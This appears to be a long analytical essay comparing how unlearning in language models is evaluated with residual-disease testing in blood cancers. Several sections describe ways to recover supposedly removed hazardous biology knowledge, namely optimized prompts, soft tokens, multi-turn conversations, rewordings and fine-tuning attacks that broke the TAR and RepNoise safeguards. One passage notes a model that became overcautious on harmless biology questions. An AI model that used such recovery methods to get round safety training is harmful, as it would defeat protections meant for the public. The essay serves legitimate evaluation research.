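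A model retrained without the deleted records should therefore score near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder required a score between 0.45 and 0.55. They used two public collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (text from books), and two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each of three runs, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then retrained it on the 800 to be kept.

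On the abstracts, the retrained models scored 0.474 and 0.473. On the books, they scored 0.122 (Llama) and 0.257 (Qwen). Llama's score on the books means that the test rated the deleted records as more familiar than the comparison records in 88% of pairs, even though the retrained model had never seen the deleted ones in fine-tuning. A developer who had deleted the records perfectly would therefore have failed this test.

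The problem was probably the comparison records. BookMIA sorts its texts by whether they were likely to be in a model's pretraining data. Gulati and Wunder drew the deleted and retained records from the "likely" group and the comparison records from the "unlikely" group, which consists of different books. Fine-tuning on the 800 retained records apparently made other texts from the "likely" group more familiar to the model. Checking the original model would not have exposed the problem, because the two groups scored about 0.46 before fine-tuning.

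When the researchers replaced the comparison records with 300 unused ones from the "likely" group, Qwen's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this fix after seeing the failure, and only on Qwen, so the result supports their explanation for just that one combination of model and collection.

### Deletion or damage

A score near 0.5 can also come from a broken model, which finds everything equally unfamiliar. Gulati and Wunder therefore required an unlearned model to meet several conditions at once:

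- The membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the deleted records rises at least half as much as it does under exact retraining, while the loss on the retained records changes by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rises by no more than 10% on retained or held-out text.
- The training run finishes without numerical failure.

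Two more controls showed how far the loss moves when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices moved the loss on the target records by less than 1% of the shift that exact retraining causes. A routine update on 200 new records moved it by 13% on the abstracts and 6% on the books. These controls serve as blanks, and the required 50% is well above both.

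Exact retraining met all the conditions in all three runs with Llama on the abstracts. Three unlearning methods that need less computation did not meet them all in any tested configuration. With one of these methods, four of the seven strengths tested gave an average membership score inside the accepted range, but these four raised perplexity on the retained records by factors of between about 13 and 49 million. A developer who checked only the membership score would have reported successful deletion from a model that could barely predict text.

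Averaging also hid failures. One setting met the loss and perplexity conditions on average across its three runs, but only one run met both, and none passed the membership test.

This evidence comes from small models and concerns records added by fine-tuning, not hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Gulati and Wunder do not claim that the three methods fail in general. When a model has learned virology from an unknown number of documents, an evaluator usually cannot run the control that exposed the BookMIA problem, so a badly chosen comparison would be much harder to notice.

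### Sixty models that do or do not know

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) checked 12 metrics on a larger set of known cases. They trained 30 small models on the facts about invented authors that models are supposed to forget in the TOFU benchmark. The facts appeared as questions, biographies or paraphrases. They trained another 30 models on similar material without those facts. For each metric, they calculated an AUC, the probability that the metric scores a model that learned the facts higher than one that did not.

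They also tested whether a metric's results would hold up after a model was changed. From about 400 unlearned models, they kept those that were still useful and that had forgotten the facts according to the metric. They then changed these models in two ways. First, they rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model smaller, which adds no knowledge. Second, they trained the model on the forgotten facts again and compared its progress with that of a model learning them for the first time. If the unlearned model learned faster, the metric had probably failed to detect some remaining knowledge. The best possible score on both tests is 1.

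| Metric | AUC on known cases | After rounding | After retraining on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the true answer over a similar false one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (MinK) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| How little of the answer the model needs before it completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap with the true answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased true answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

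Word overlap ranks about one pair in five wrongly. Membership inference separates the known cases well, but rounding often changes its verdict. Extraction strength, the third metric in the table, had the best combined score of the 12 metrics.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when true cases are rare. Gulati and Wunder had two detectors that identified deleted records with AUCs above 0.99. They projected that with one deleted record for every 100 others, between 37% and 79% of the flagged records would be deleted ones.

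The comparison of 60 models is the closest unlearning research has come to validating a test the way a hospital would, but it has no equivalent of the dilution step. Dorna and colleagues report how well each metric separates models that learned the facts from models that did not. Without reporting how few facts a model could retain before the metric missed them, they provide no limit of detection.

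The ranking may not hold for other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats the comparison with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. Two word-overlap metrics ranked first and second overall, whereas ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, ranked eighth of 12 in the text-only comparison. Evaluators may therefore need new controls for each kind of model, as hematologists do for each method.

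### Tests that supply the answer

A recovery test trains a model a little further and checks whether the missing knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues asked whether such tests uncover knowledge or add it. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, which therefore cannot have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy on the test questions rose significantly, although a fact about one invented author implies nothing about another. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model choose the right option. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, an evaluator could easily have mistaken the improvement for residual knowledge.

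Prompts can also supply information. Some tests use an optimization program to find a string of text that, placed before a question, gets a treated model to answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of the length used in such tests can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions would take about 1,430 bits, so the answers would fit. To show that a string can carry information in practice, they overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP questions and used that copy to find a string. Placing the string before each question raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. However, an evaluator would not normally have the help of a model trained on the test questions, so the experiment does not establish that earlier recoveries were false.

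The result also depended on how the researchers obtained the model's answer. In another experiment with an optimized string, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the answer and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. The researchers recommend that evaluators report results in several formats and disclose how much information a test could have added.

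One test cannot distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that never had it. It feeds a model "soft tokens", optimized numerical inputs that correspond to no actual word. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this test extracted the supposedly unlearned information from every model tested, including base models that had never been fine-tuned on it. A single soft token could also make a model produce 150 random characters, so a positive result from this test is not evidence that the model knew the information.

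Xu and colleagues therefore want audits to include strings the model never learned. They add that when a test changes a model, for instance by training it or rounding its weights, the evaluator should change the reference model in the same way. That comparison would have exposed the problem with Phi-1.5, and Dorna and colleagues built one like it into their retraining score.

### The same attack, five times

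Recovery tests can also miss knowledge that is there. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two methods meant to keep a model safe even after further training. One of them, TAR, combines unlearning with training intended to make the unlearning hard to reverse. The treated model scored about 25% on WMDP biology. Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the 28 attacks its developers had tested. The developers had reported that two of the three failed completely and one brought the score back to about 45%.

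Qi and colleagues ran each of the three five more times with the developers' code, changing only the random choices made during training. The published results were within the range they found, but in all three cases the highest score exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before treatment. The other method, RepNoise, had looked durable in a test whose code contained no randomness. When the researchers varied the order of the training examples, some runs made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

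If a recovery attempt works one time in five, a single run will miss the residual knowledge 80% of the time, and five runs will all miss it 33% of the time. Averaging results makes this worse, because someone who wants the knowledge back needs only one success. The TAR paper reported good average results against 28 attacks, but one attack in its results had largely broken the protection, and 20 of the 28 used the same training procedure with different settings.

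Recovery was also more consistent with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. An earlier version of the TAR model scored near 25% in the standard format and above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format and had people or another model read the answers from its replies. The later version did not have this weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

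Both methods also failed after training on material unrelated to the target, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that the information was never removed. The Phi-1.5 result is a reason not to draw that conclusion until the same training has been repeated on a model that never had the knowledge.

They advise developers to claim protection only against the kinds of attack they have tested, and compare this to how burglar-resistant safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer learns what the safe was tested against and can judge whether that is enough.

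### Known cases for dangerous knowledge

For hazardous biology, the only readily available known positive is the model before unlearning. A test that finds the knowledge there can detect it at full strength, much as a leukemia test can detect the disease in marrow taken at diagnosis, but it may still miss a small amount left after unlearning.

Blanks, cases where the knowledge is known to be absent, are scarce. Retraining a model from scratch without the material is usually impractical, so the best substitute is a model trained on filtered data, though it is imperfect. A model that predates the material, as Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, is a reliable blank only for invented or very recent facts. This rules out most of virology, which is older than any language model. Random strings work as blanks for a test that tries to extract exact text, but they can't be used to calibrate a multiple-choice exam.

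Calibration studies still lack a weak positive, a model known to retain, say, 5% of a hazardous subject. To make one, someone would have to teach a model dangerous material on purpose. Using facts about invented authors avoids that risk, but unconnected facts added in fine-tuning may not behave like a science that a model learned from thousands of overlapping documents. The limits of detection calculated earlier for WMDP therefore rest on a hypothetical guesser and weak positive, and nobody has checked them against real models of either kind.

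It also seems that no reference model exists with an agreed amount of hazardous knowledge, which different evaluators could test to compare their results. The closest equivalent to the four-laboratory exercise is the work of Qi and colleagues, who could repeat the tests on TAR and RepNoise because the developers had published the weights and code.

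## Clinical cohorts: negative tests and later relapse

Calibration shows how little leukemia a test can detect in a sample. A patient's outcome after a negative result also depends on where the disease is and how it behaves, so hematologists follow patients for years and compare those who tested negative with those who tested positive. In acute myeloid leukemia, patients who test negative do much better, but a large minority still relapse or die within five years.

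### Five years after a negative result

Short, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Measurable Residual Disease With Survival Outcomes*, pooled 81 publications covering 11,151 patients with acute myeloid leukemia. When a publication included survival curves for both groups, they digitized the curves and reconstructed the underlying data. Otherwise, they used the published hazard ratios or survival rates.

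An estimated 64% of patients who tested negative were alive without a relapse at five years, compared with 25% of those who tested positive. The estimates for survival with or without a relapse were 68% and 34%. The 95% intervals for relapse-free survival, 59% to 70% and 20% to 32%, are narrow compared with the gap between the two groups.

The difference appeared in adults and children, at every stage of treatment, and with every kind of test except microscopic examination of the chromosomes, the least sensitive method, which only two of the studies had used. But more sensitive tests did not always predict better. Blood tests separated the two groups better than marrow tests did, although leukemia is scarcer in blood. Only five studies used blood, so that result could easily change.

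So about 36% of the patients with a negative test relapsed or died within five years. This pooled figure doesn't separate relapses from deaths in remission, which were caused by infections or the treatment itself. *A Novel Approach to Prognostic Factors and Risk Stratification in Pediatric AML* (Leśniak, Sekunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate for relapse alone of 20% to 25% among children who test negative after the first round of chemotherapy.

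How much a negative result improves a patient's outlook depends on how many patients test positive. If half do, 55.5% of all patients relapse or die within five years, compared with 36% of those who test negative. A negative result therefore divides the odds of relapse or death by about 2.2. On a test that meets the standard laboratory limits, a negative result divides the odds of residual disease at the limit of detection by 19. The clinical effect is much smaller because the laboratory calculation leaves out factors such as disease below the limit, disease the needle didn't reach, and deaths from other causes.

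Clinical sensitivity, the share of later relapses that the test had flagged, also depends on the mix of patients. Even if the outlook after each result stayed the same, the test would have flagged 68% of the relapses and deaths if half the patients tested positive, but 41% if a quarter did.

Part of the gap between the two groups of patients comes from the genetics of their disease rather than from how well treatment worked. In a hospital cohort in Sydney, van der Linde, Gatt and colleagues (2023), in *Measurable Residual Disease (MRD) by Flow Cytometry*, found that 53% of positive results in acute myeloid leukemia came from patients whose disease was genetically high-risk. Those patients would probably have done worse than average whatever the test found.

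A test can also be reported as negative after detecting some leukemia. Under the European LeukemiaNet consensus in *2021 Update on MRD in acute myeloid leukemia* (Heuser, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a flow cytometry result is positive only if leukemia cells make up at least 0.1% of white cells, so a laboratory that detects them at 0.05% may report a negative. The experts chose 0.1% because it lies above the background in normal and recovering marrow, but they acknowledge that lower levels may still indicate active disease and that one trial validated a cutoff of 0.035%. *2025 Update on MRD in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (Cloos, Valk and colleagues, 2025) has since revised the consensus, with at least 90% agreement on 53 of its 56 recommendations.

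### How a test misses cancer

The simplest cause of a false negative is testing too few cells. The 2021 consensus requires more than 500,000 white cells before a laboratory calls a flow cytometry result negative. The Sydney laboratory aimed for that number but reported results from as few as 100,000. It needed a cluster of 20 abnormal cells to detect leukemia, and it called a result positive when abnormal cells made up more than 0.01% of the total. In 100,000 cells, a cluster of 20 is 0.02%, so a patient with leukemia at 0.015% could be above the laboratory's cutoff and still test negative.

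A shortage of material also limits tests for tumor DNA in the blood. Tartaglione and colleagues estimate that a standard blood draw contains a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of copies of the genome. If a test finds no tumor DNA in 10,000 copies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the share that comes from the tumor. That is 30 times the level that the myeloma criterion requires a marrow test to detect.

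Dilution is harder to notice because the sample can contain plenty of cells, but too many from blood. Some blood is drawn along with the marrow, and later draws contain more of it than the first. If half of the cells come from blood, where leukemia cells are about ten times rarer, marrow with 0.1% leukemia cells gives a reading of 0.055% and the patient tests negative. Tettero and colleagues advise using less than 5 milliliters from the first draw.

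They also describe signs of dilution, such as mature neutrophils, a common white blood cell, making up more than 90% of the cells in a sample. The experts did not agree on one check for routine use, partly because of the cost and delay. When dilution is evident, they want a second marrow sample within two weeks. Flow cytometry can reveal dilution because it also identifies normal cells, but sequencing for one cancer's DNA signature cannot reveal it directly.

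Even an undiluted sample comes from only one spot, usually in the hip bone. In myeloma, researchers who sequenced cancer from several sites found that some lesions contained high-risk groups of cells that were absent from the hip sample. Van Galen, Willis and colleagues (2026), in *Measurable residual disease testing in acute myeloid leukemia*, note emerging evidence that leukemia clones (groups of cells descended from one mutated cell) are also spread unevenly through the marrow. Nobody yet knows whether sampling several sites would predict relapse better.

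Myeloma can also form tumors in soft tissue outside the marrow, and these may persist or grow while the marrow tests negative. Doctors follow them mainly with PET/CT scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Tartaglione and colleagues describe one patient whose marrow disease was responding to treatment while tumors elsewhere progressed. The level of a tumor mutation in the patient's blood rose along with the tumors. A marrow test alone would have missed this progression, though this is a single case.

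The cancer can also change so that the test no longer detects it. Some myeloma drugs bind to CD38, a surface protein that laboratories use to find plasma cells by flow cytometry, and treatment with them can alter how the remaining cells appear on the test. Many patients with acute myeloid leukemia have a mutation in the NPM1 gene that a sensitive genetic test can track for years, but some of them relapse with leukemia that lacks the mutation. In children, a relapse often brings mutations that were not detected at diagnosis. Tartaglione and colleagues report that the cancer's genetics differ from those at diagnosis in about half of myeloma relapses.

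A myeloma clone that once made whole antibodies, which consist of heavy and light chains, may start to release only light chains. A blood test for pieces of the heavy chain will miss that relapse. A test for light chains should reveal it within days, because the body clears light chains in hours and their level follows the disease closely.

In a few patients, the first test's negative result may have been correct. Heuser and colleagues cite patients with NPM1-mutated leukemia who later developed leukemia or a related marrow disorder from clonal hematopoiesis, the non-leukemic clones of mutated blood cells that some older people carry. In such a patient, the original leukemia could be gone, and the relapse would be a different disease.

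### Mutations that are not leukemia

Clonal hematopoiesis is also a common source of false positives. The mutations involved occur in leukemia too, and the clone often survives chemotherapy, so a sequencing test can detect a leukemia-associated mutation in someone who has no leukemia left. Under the 2021 consensus, laboratories should ignore mutations in three genes where this happens often (DNMT3A, TET2 and ASXL1). They should also ignore inherited mutations, which appear in about half of a person's copies of the gene however well treatment has worked.

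A laboratory that ignores these genes may discard a real warning. Van Galen and colleagues point out that mutations in one of them, ASXL1, recur in leukemia that resists treatment. If a patient has no other usable mutation, the consensus recommends flow cytometry or another genetic test. These mutations are hard to interpret partly because standard sequencing pools the DNA of all the cells in a sample. If half of the gene copies carry one mutation and half carry another, the laboratory cannot tell whether the same cells have both. Sequencing cells one at a time could show whether they do, but hospitals do not yet use this method routinely.

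A clone that isn't leukemia can still be harmful. Van Galen and colleagues cite a 95% chance of a blood cancer within five years for people who have low blood counts, a large clone with a particular kind of mutation, and additional mutations. A positive result from such a clone is a false positive for residual leukemia, but the patient is still in danger.

When a flow cytometry laboratory suspects that recovering marrow has caused a false positive, Heuser and colleagues advise noting this in the report and suggesting another sample in two to four weeks.

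Patients who correctly test positive don't always relapse either. In NPM1-mutated leukemia, patients who still have a low level of the mutation's product at the end of chemotherapy have a very low risk of relapse, and doctors don't necessarily change their treatment if the level stays stable. Heuser and colleagues warn against acting on a single positive test.

### What a second test adds

In both flow cytometry and sequencing, laboratories can either track the leukemia's original pattern or look for anything abnormal. In flow cytometry, tracking the original pattern requires a sample from diagnosis. Laboratories without one can still look for cells in regions of a plot where normal marrow cells do not fall.

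The 2021 consensus by Heuser and colleagues recommends combining the two methods, as Tettero and colleagues do, and 88% of the experts agreed. For sequencing, it accepts either following the patient's known mutations or scanning a panel of genes. It recommends reporting a newly appearing mutation only if it is clearly above the background. Using both methods helps when markers have changed, but not when the sample is diluted or the needle is badly placed.

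Flow cytometry and genetic tests measure different things, and in acute myeloid leukemia their results often differ. Van der Linde and colleagues compared 82 pairs of results from samples taken at the same time and found no significant correlation (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank). In B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a related cancer, 101 pairs had a moderate correlation of 0.40. Earlier studies they cite found that the two methods agreed in 57% of samples from patients with NPM1 mutations and 67% of samples from another genetic group.

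The Sydney results come from one hospital. Only 29 of the 87 patients with acute myeloid leukemia had a marker that the genetic tests could follow, so many of the 82 pairs were repeated tests on the same people. Disagreement was especially common after a transplant. A low correlation means the tests are not interchangeable, but it doesn't establish which one is right.

Relapse rates are better evidence. According to Heuser and colleagues, patients with one positive and one negative result relapse more often than those with two negatives and less often than those with two positives. If one test added nothing, its result would not help doctors predict relapse once they knew the other. Heuser and colleagues also cite 150 patients in whom the sensitive test no longer found the NPM1 mutation. In 15% of them, sequencing detected another mutation outside the three excluded genes, and these patients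 had significantly shorter survival.

A second test can also correct a false positive. Some patients with B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia have low levels of a fused gene called BCR::ABL1 after treatment. *Measurable Residual Disease in Adult Acute B-Lymphoblastic Leukemia* explains that the gene may come from a benign clone, and that these patients' outlook is often no worse if sequencing for the leukemia's own signature is negative.

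In myeloma, flow cytometry and sequencing agree much more often. Tartaglione and colleagues report agreement often above 85% when laboratories ran both on the same marrow sample, with a sensitivity of one cell in 100,000. This is reassuring about the laboratories, and a second marrow test would usually change the result for fewer than about one patient in seven. But agreement between marrow tests is little evidence about disease elsewhere in the body.

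A blood test avoids that problem. The antibody that a patient's myeloma secretes has its own sequence, so mass spectrometry can recognize the antibody or its fragments by mass. The most sensitive versions detect about 0.001 grams per liter of blood serum, while the conventional test needs about 0.2. In a pooled analysis of patients who took the drug carfilzomib, 89% of those who tested negative by both mass spectrometry of blood and sequencing of marrow were alive without progression after five years.

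That figure is encouraging, but measuring what the second test contributed would also require the rate among patients who were negative on marrow sequencing and positive in the blood. The patients had also all received the same family of treatments, and most studies of the double-negative result retrospectively analyzed samples from trials designed for other purposes. Tartaglione and colleagues would keep combined marrow and blood testing within clinical trials until prospective studies validate it.

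The blood test cannot replace the marrow test either. In 8% to 21% of patients, blood tests find nothing although the marrow contains disease. Mass spectrometry may miss a myeloma that secretes little or no protein, and whole antibodies stay in the blood for some time, so the test is late to show both remission and relapse. Tartaglione and colleagues object to calling every disagreement between blood and marrow tests a false negative, because blood and marrow can contain different amounts of disease. In chronic lymphocytic leukemia, some drugs clear the blood before the marrow, so *The Impact of Minimal Residual Disease Measurement* suggests confirming a negative blood test with a marrow sample.

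### Predicting relapse and judging a treatment

A trial can measure residual disease within months, but survival data take years. If a drug's effect on residual disease reliably predicted its effect on survival, regulators could approve good drugs sooner. A strong link between negative tests and longer survival in individual patients isn't enough to establish this. Patients who test negative may have had a more treatable leukemia to begin with, and a drug could remove the cells that a test detects while leaving the ones that cause relapse. Researchers therefore compare randomized trials to see whether the drugs that produced more negative tests also prolonged survival.

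The HARMONY Alliance, a European public-private partnership, made this comparison for acute myeloid leukemia. Jesse Tettero, who also led the work on flow cytometry standards, presented the results in December 2025. The analysis covered 1,858 adults from seven randomized trials that each added a drug or a placebo to standard intensive chemotherapy. Doctors had tested the patients after two rounds of treatment, using flow cytometry or the genetic test for NPM1.

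Patients who tested positive died at 1.66 times the rate of those who tested negative, after adjustment for other risk factors, according to The ASCO Post's *New Pooled Analysis Strengthens Case for MRD as Surrogate Endpoint in AML*. Short and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.8. Adjustment probably explains part of the difference, since a patient's age and genetics already indicate some of the risk that a positive test predicts.

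For the comparison between trials, the researchers used only flow cytometry results, from 1,268 patients. They calculated R², the share of the variation in survival benefit explained by the effect on residual disease. They had decided in advance to call the link strong if R² was above 0.8 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 0.6.

| Patients | Odds ratio for survival, positive against negative (95% interval) | R² between trials (95% interval) |
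|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 (0.32–0.47) | 0.91 (0.56–1.00) |
| Without a transplant | 0.33 (0.25–0.41) | 0.99 (0.94–1.00) |
| With a transplant | 0.61 (0.42–0.81) | 0.54 (0.00–1.00) |

The overall R² met the first condition and narrowly missed the second. For patients with a transplant, the interval covers every possible value, so the trials provide almost no information about them. A transplant comes after the test and can cure patients who tested positive, which would weaken any link. The result for patients without a transplant looks nearly perfect, but it comes from seven trials at most, and Tettero urged caution for that reason.

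The odds ratios are easy to misread. If 68% of patients with a negative test survive, as in the meta-analysis, an odds ratio of 0.39 means that about 45% of those with a positive test do. ecancer's *Measurable residual disease shows strong potential as an early indicator of survival* (2025) overstated this difference when it reported that patients who tested positive were less than half as likely to survive.

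CancerNetwork's *MRD May Predict Survival in Induction Chemotherapy AML Trials* lists further limits. The analysis covered only intensive chemotherapy in Europe, not the gentler drug combinations that many older patients now receive. The trials had not fully standardized their tests, and the researchers could not access several relevant data sets. Tettero suggested that regulators might base provisional approval on residual disease while a trial continues to collect survival data. That seems reasonable because the evidence is strong but narrow.

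Other blood cancers show why the comparison between trials is necessary. In *Measurable residual disease is not a universally reliable surrogate for progression-free survival*, Simon and Al-Sawaf (2026) discuss a meta-analysis of 43 trials in chronic lymphocytic leukemia, with 9,628 patients. Those with detectable disease had 3.67 times the risk of progression or death, a stronger link than in the HARMONY analysis, but R² between trials was only 0.06. In that disease, the test predicts well for individual patients but is almost useless for ranking drugs. In *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate result for myeloma, with a strong link in patients and a moderate one between trials.

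Even a perfect link between trials wouldn't show how to treat a patient who has just tested positive. More chemotherapy or a transplant might prevent the relapse, or might add harm without changing the outcome. Following patients cannot separate these possibilities, because transplant recipients differ from other patients in age, fitness and genetics. In *Prognostic and therapeutic implications of measurable residual disease in acute myeloid leukemia*, Aitken, Ravandi and colleagues (2021) consider the added risk of relapse overwhelmingly evident but the consequences for treatment much less clear. All the experts in the 2021 consensus agreed that doctors should consider individualized treatment for certain patients who test positive, preferably within a trial. They rated the evidence for that recommendation at level V, where level I is the strongest.

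## Experiments on unlearned models: what different tests find

Researchers give several tests to the same unlearned models and compare the results, because no later event shows which test was right, as a relapse can with a leukemia patient. In most of these experiments, plain questions reveal almost none of the targeted knowledge, harder prompts reveal more, and a little further training brings much of it back. Tests that read a model's internal activity have given conflicting results, sometimes for the same unlearning method.

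| Kind of test | What it reads | What it can miss | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Answers to plainly worded questions | Knowledge that appears only under other wordings or after training | An ordinary user can get the answer |
| Reworded or translated questions | Answers to the same questions in other forms | Wordings that nobody tried | A user who finds the wording can get the answer, unless the model guessed or the prompt supplied it |
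| Answer probabilities | The probability of the right answer, whether or not the model writes it | Knowledge with no effect on the output | The model still favors the answer, or unlearning has pushed it unusually low |
| Internal probes | Activity in the model's hidden layers | Knowledge that this activity does not contain in a form the probe can read | Someone with the weights and a trained probe can read a trace |
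| Recovery tests | Answers after a little further training | Knowledge that this particular training does not bring back | Someone with the weights can restore the knowledge, unless the training taught it afresh |

### Plain questions and harder ones

Two unlearned models can score nearly the same on direct questions but very differently when testers try other ways of drawing out the answers. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared five unlearning methods. One was RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP and which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. Another was SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on WMDP biology before treatment, 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO. The researchers then tried several ways of drawing out the answers and recorded the most successful one for each model. The RMU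 model reached 28.1% and the SimNPO model 60.1%.

The 60.1% came from a test that uses the model's weights to search for an effective prompt. Two tests that only exchange messages with the model recovered nothing. The pattern was different for ELM, a method that trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. After ELM was applied to Zephyr-7B, a conversation over several turns raised the model's score from 26.6% to 54.1%, which was higher than the score from the weight-based search. Keeping a model's weights private may therefore not prevent recovery. Weight-based searches can also put information into the prompt, as Feng and colleagues showed, so some of the accuracy they recover may not be residual knowledge.

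RMU's resistance to extraction on Llama-3-8B is also less impressive than it looks, because dangerous biology is hard to extract from any model that has lost its ordinary biology. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe questions on neighboring topics in biology, with the help of GPT-5.2. The untreated model answered all of them correctly, and the RMU model answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40%. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B kept its MMLU score almost intact, but its score on the safe questions still fell from 98% to 47%.

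*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between standard scores and results on harder prompts when it tested four unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors. The standard score, Forget Quality, compares an unlearned model's behavior with that of a model that never trained on those authors. The methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999, where 1 is the best possible. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts in eight styles, and a third judged how much of the right answer each reply contained. By this measure, between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies leaked, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

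These percentages probably overstate how much the models retained. The paper's main example of a leak is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model never trained on information about him could guess from his name. When a person checked ten replies, the automatic judge was right about seven, and two of its three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues compare the leak rates with those of the model before unlearning, but a model that never learned about the authors would be a better comparison. In the leak@k experiments, such a model often guessed correctly when given enough tries. Still, a Forget Quality of 0.999 evidently doesn't reliably indicate what a model will produce under persistent prompting.

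The same four models leaked far less when the questions were in another language. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks, most of them in German and Spanish and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The researchers scored replies by counting words shared with a reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with it, so the low rate may partly reflect the scoring. Testers still have a reason to keep translated questions, because the Harry Potter model gave the right answer in Russian.

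*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison of rewordings, tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models. Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% after either RMU or ELM. One rewording raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%. No rewording produced a comparable increase in models treated with the other seven methods, although several of those models had also become worse at general questions.

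### Answer probabilities

A model can know the answer and still score low if it doesn't reply in the expected form. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored every other reply as a guess, at 25%. This gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, close to the overall score of about 30%. The ELM model gave a valid letter 90% of the time and reached about the same score.

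Bad formatting might have hidden correct answers in the models' replies, so accuracy was also measured by taking whichever of the four letters had the highest probability, regardless of the reply. This measure correlated strongly with accuracy based on the replies, so it added little. Feng and colleagues found that the answer format can matter more with optimized prompts.

A test can learn more from a model's probabilities when it compares a sentence with slightly altered versions of it. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) replaced some words with near neighbors and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss was flat around text the model had unlearned and varied more around retained or unrelated text. A small classifier trained on these patterns identified unlearned text better than tests that use one sentence at a time.

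This test identifies where somebody has intervened. It doesn't show that anyone can recover the text, and a model that never saw the text might not have the same flat pattern. WMDP has no separate set of unrelated documents, so Cohen and colleagues used its test questions as the comparison text. A classifier might therefore be partly distinguishing documents from questions.

### Reading the hidden layers

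As a language model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The output layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. An internal probe uses an earlier hidden state to predict something, such as the right answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only takes a weighted sum of the numbers.

Jang and colleagues found no meaningful trace of the answers when they used linear probes on the RMU model. They did find the answers in the ELM model once they reworded the prompts in the way that also led it to give those answers in its replies.

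*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* uses a different linear probe, which predicts whether a text belongs to the forget set. The study estimates how much information about this the unlearned model still shares with the original, up to a maximum of 1 bit. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, five unlearning methods left between 0.07 and 0.45 bits, while exact retraining left 0.002 or 0.003. This residual information correlated with attack success at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership-inference test. That is good evidence that the residual information matters, though the probe identifies forgotten texts without recovering their content.

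Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, read out content from the hidden layers of unlearned models. They trained a new output layer for each hidden layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and had it write answers to the other 20%. In one example, a news article gave the year of an event as 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new output layer at layer 28 produced 2005. On WMDP biology, RMU had a better multiple-choice score than NPO or SimNPO, but its hidden layers leaked more.

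The paper also proves that a model can keep information in its hidden states without any effect on its output. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to give each token a score, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds 3 to every score, no probability changes. A model could therefore record the answer along that direction and never reveal it. Let S be the sensitive content, μ the average position along the direction for each value of S, and ε the amount by which the effect on the scores departs from a uniform shift. Then

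information about S in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

where N(μ) is a measure of how spread out μ is and τ² is the variance of random noise along the direction. The second bound does not contain ε, so the output can be free of the information while the hidden state still has plenty of it. The proof establishes that this can happen. Whether a particular unlearning method does it is a matter for experiment.

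The experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues has a weakness that the *Auditing* study avoids. They train a new output layer on answers from the forget set, and for a model like Llama2-7B that layer has about 131 million adjustable weights. The layer could learn what such answers tend to look like, much as Phi-1.5 learned to do better on questions about authors it had not been trained on. The paper's main text does not report the same test on a model that never learned the material.

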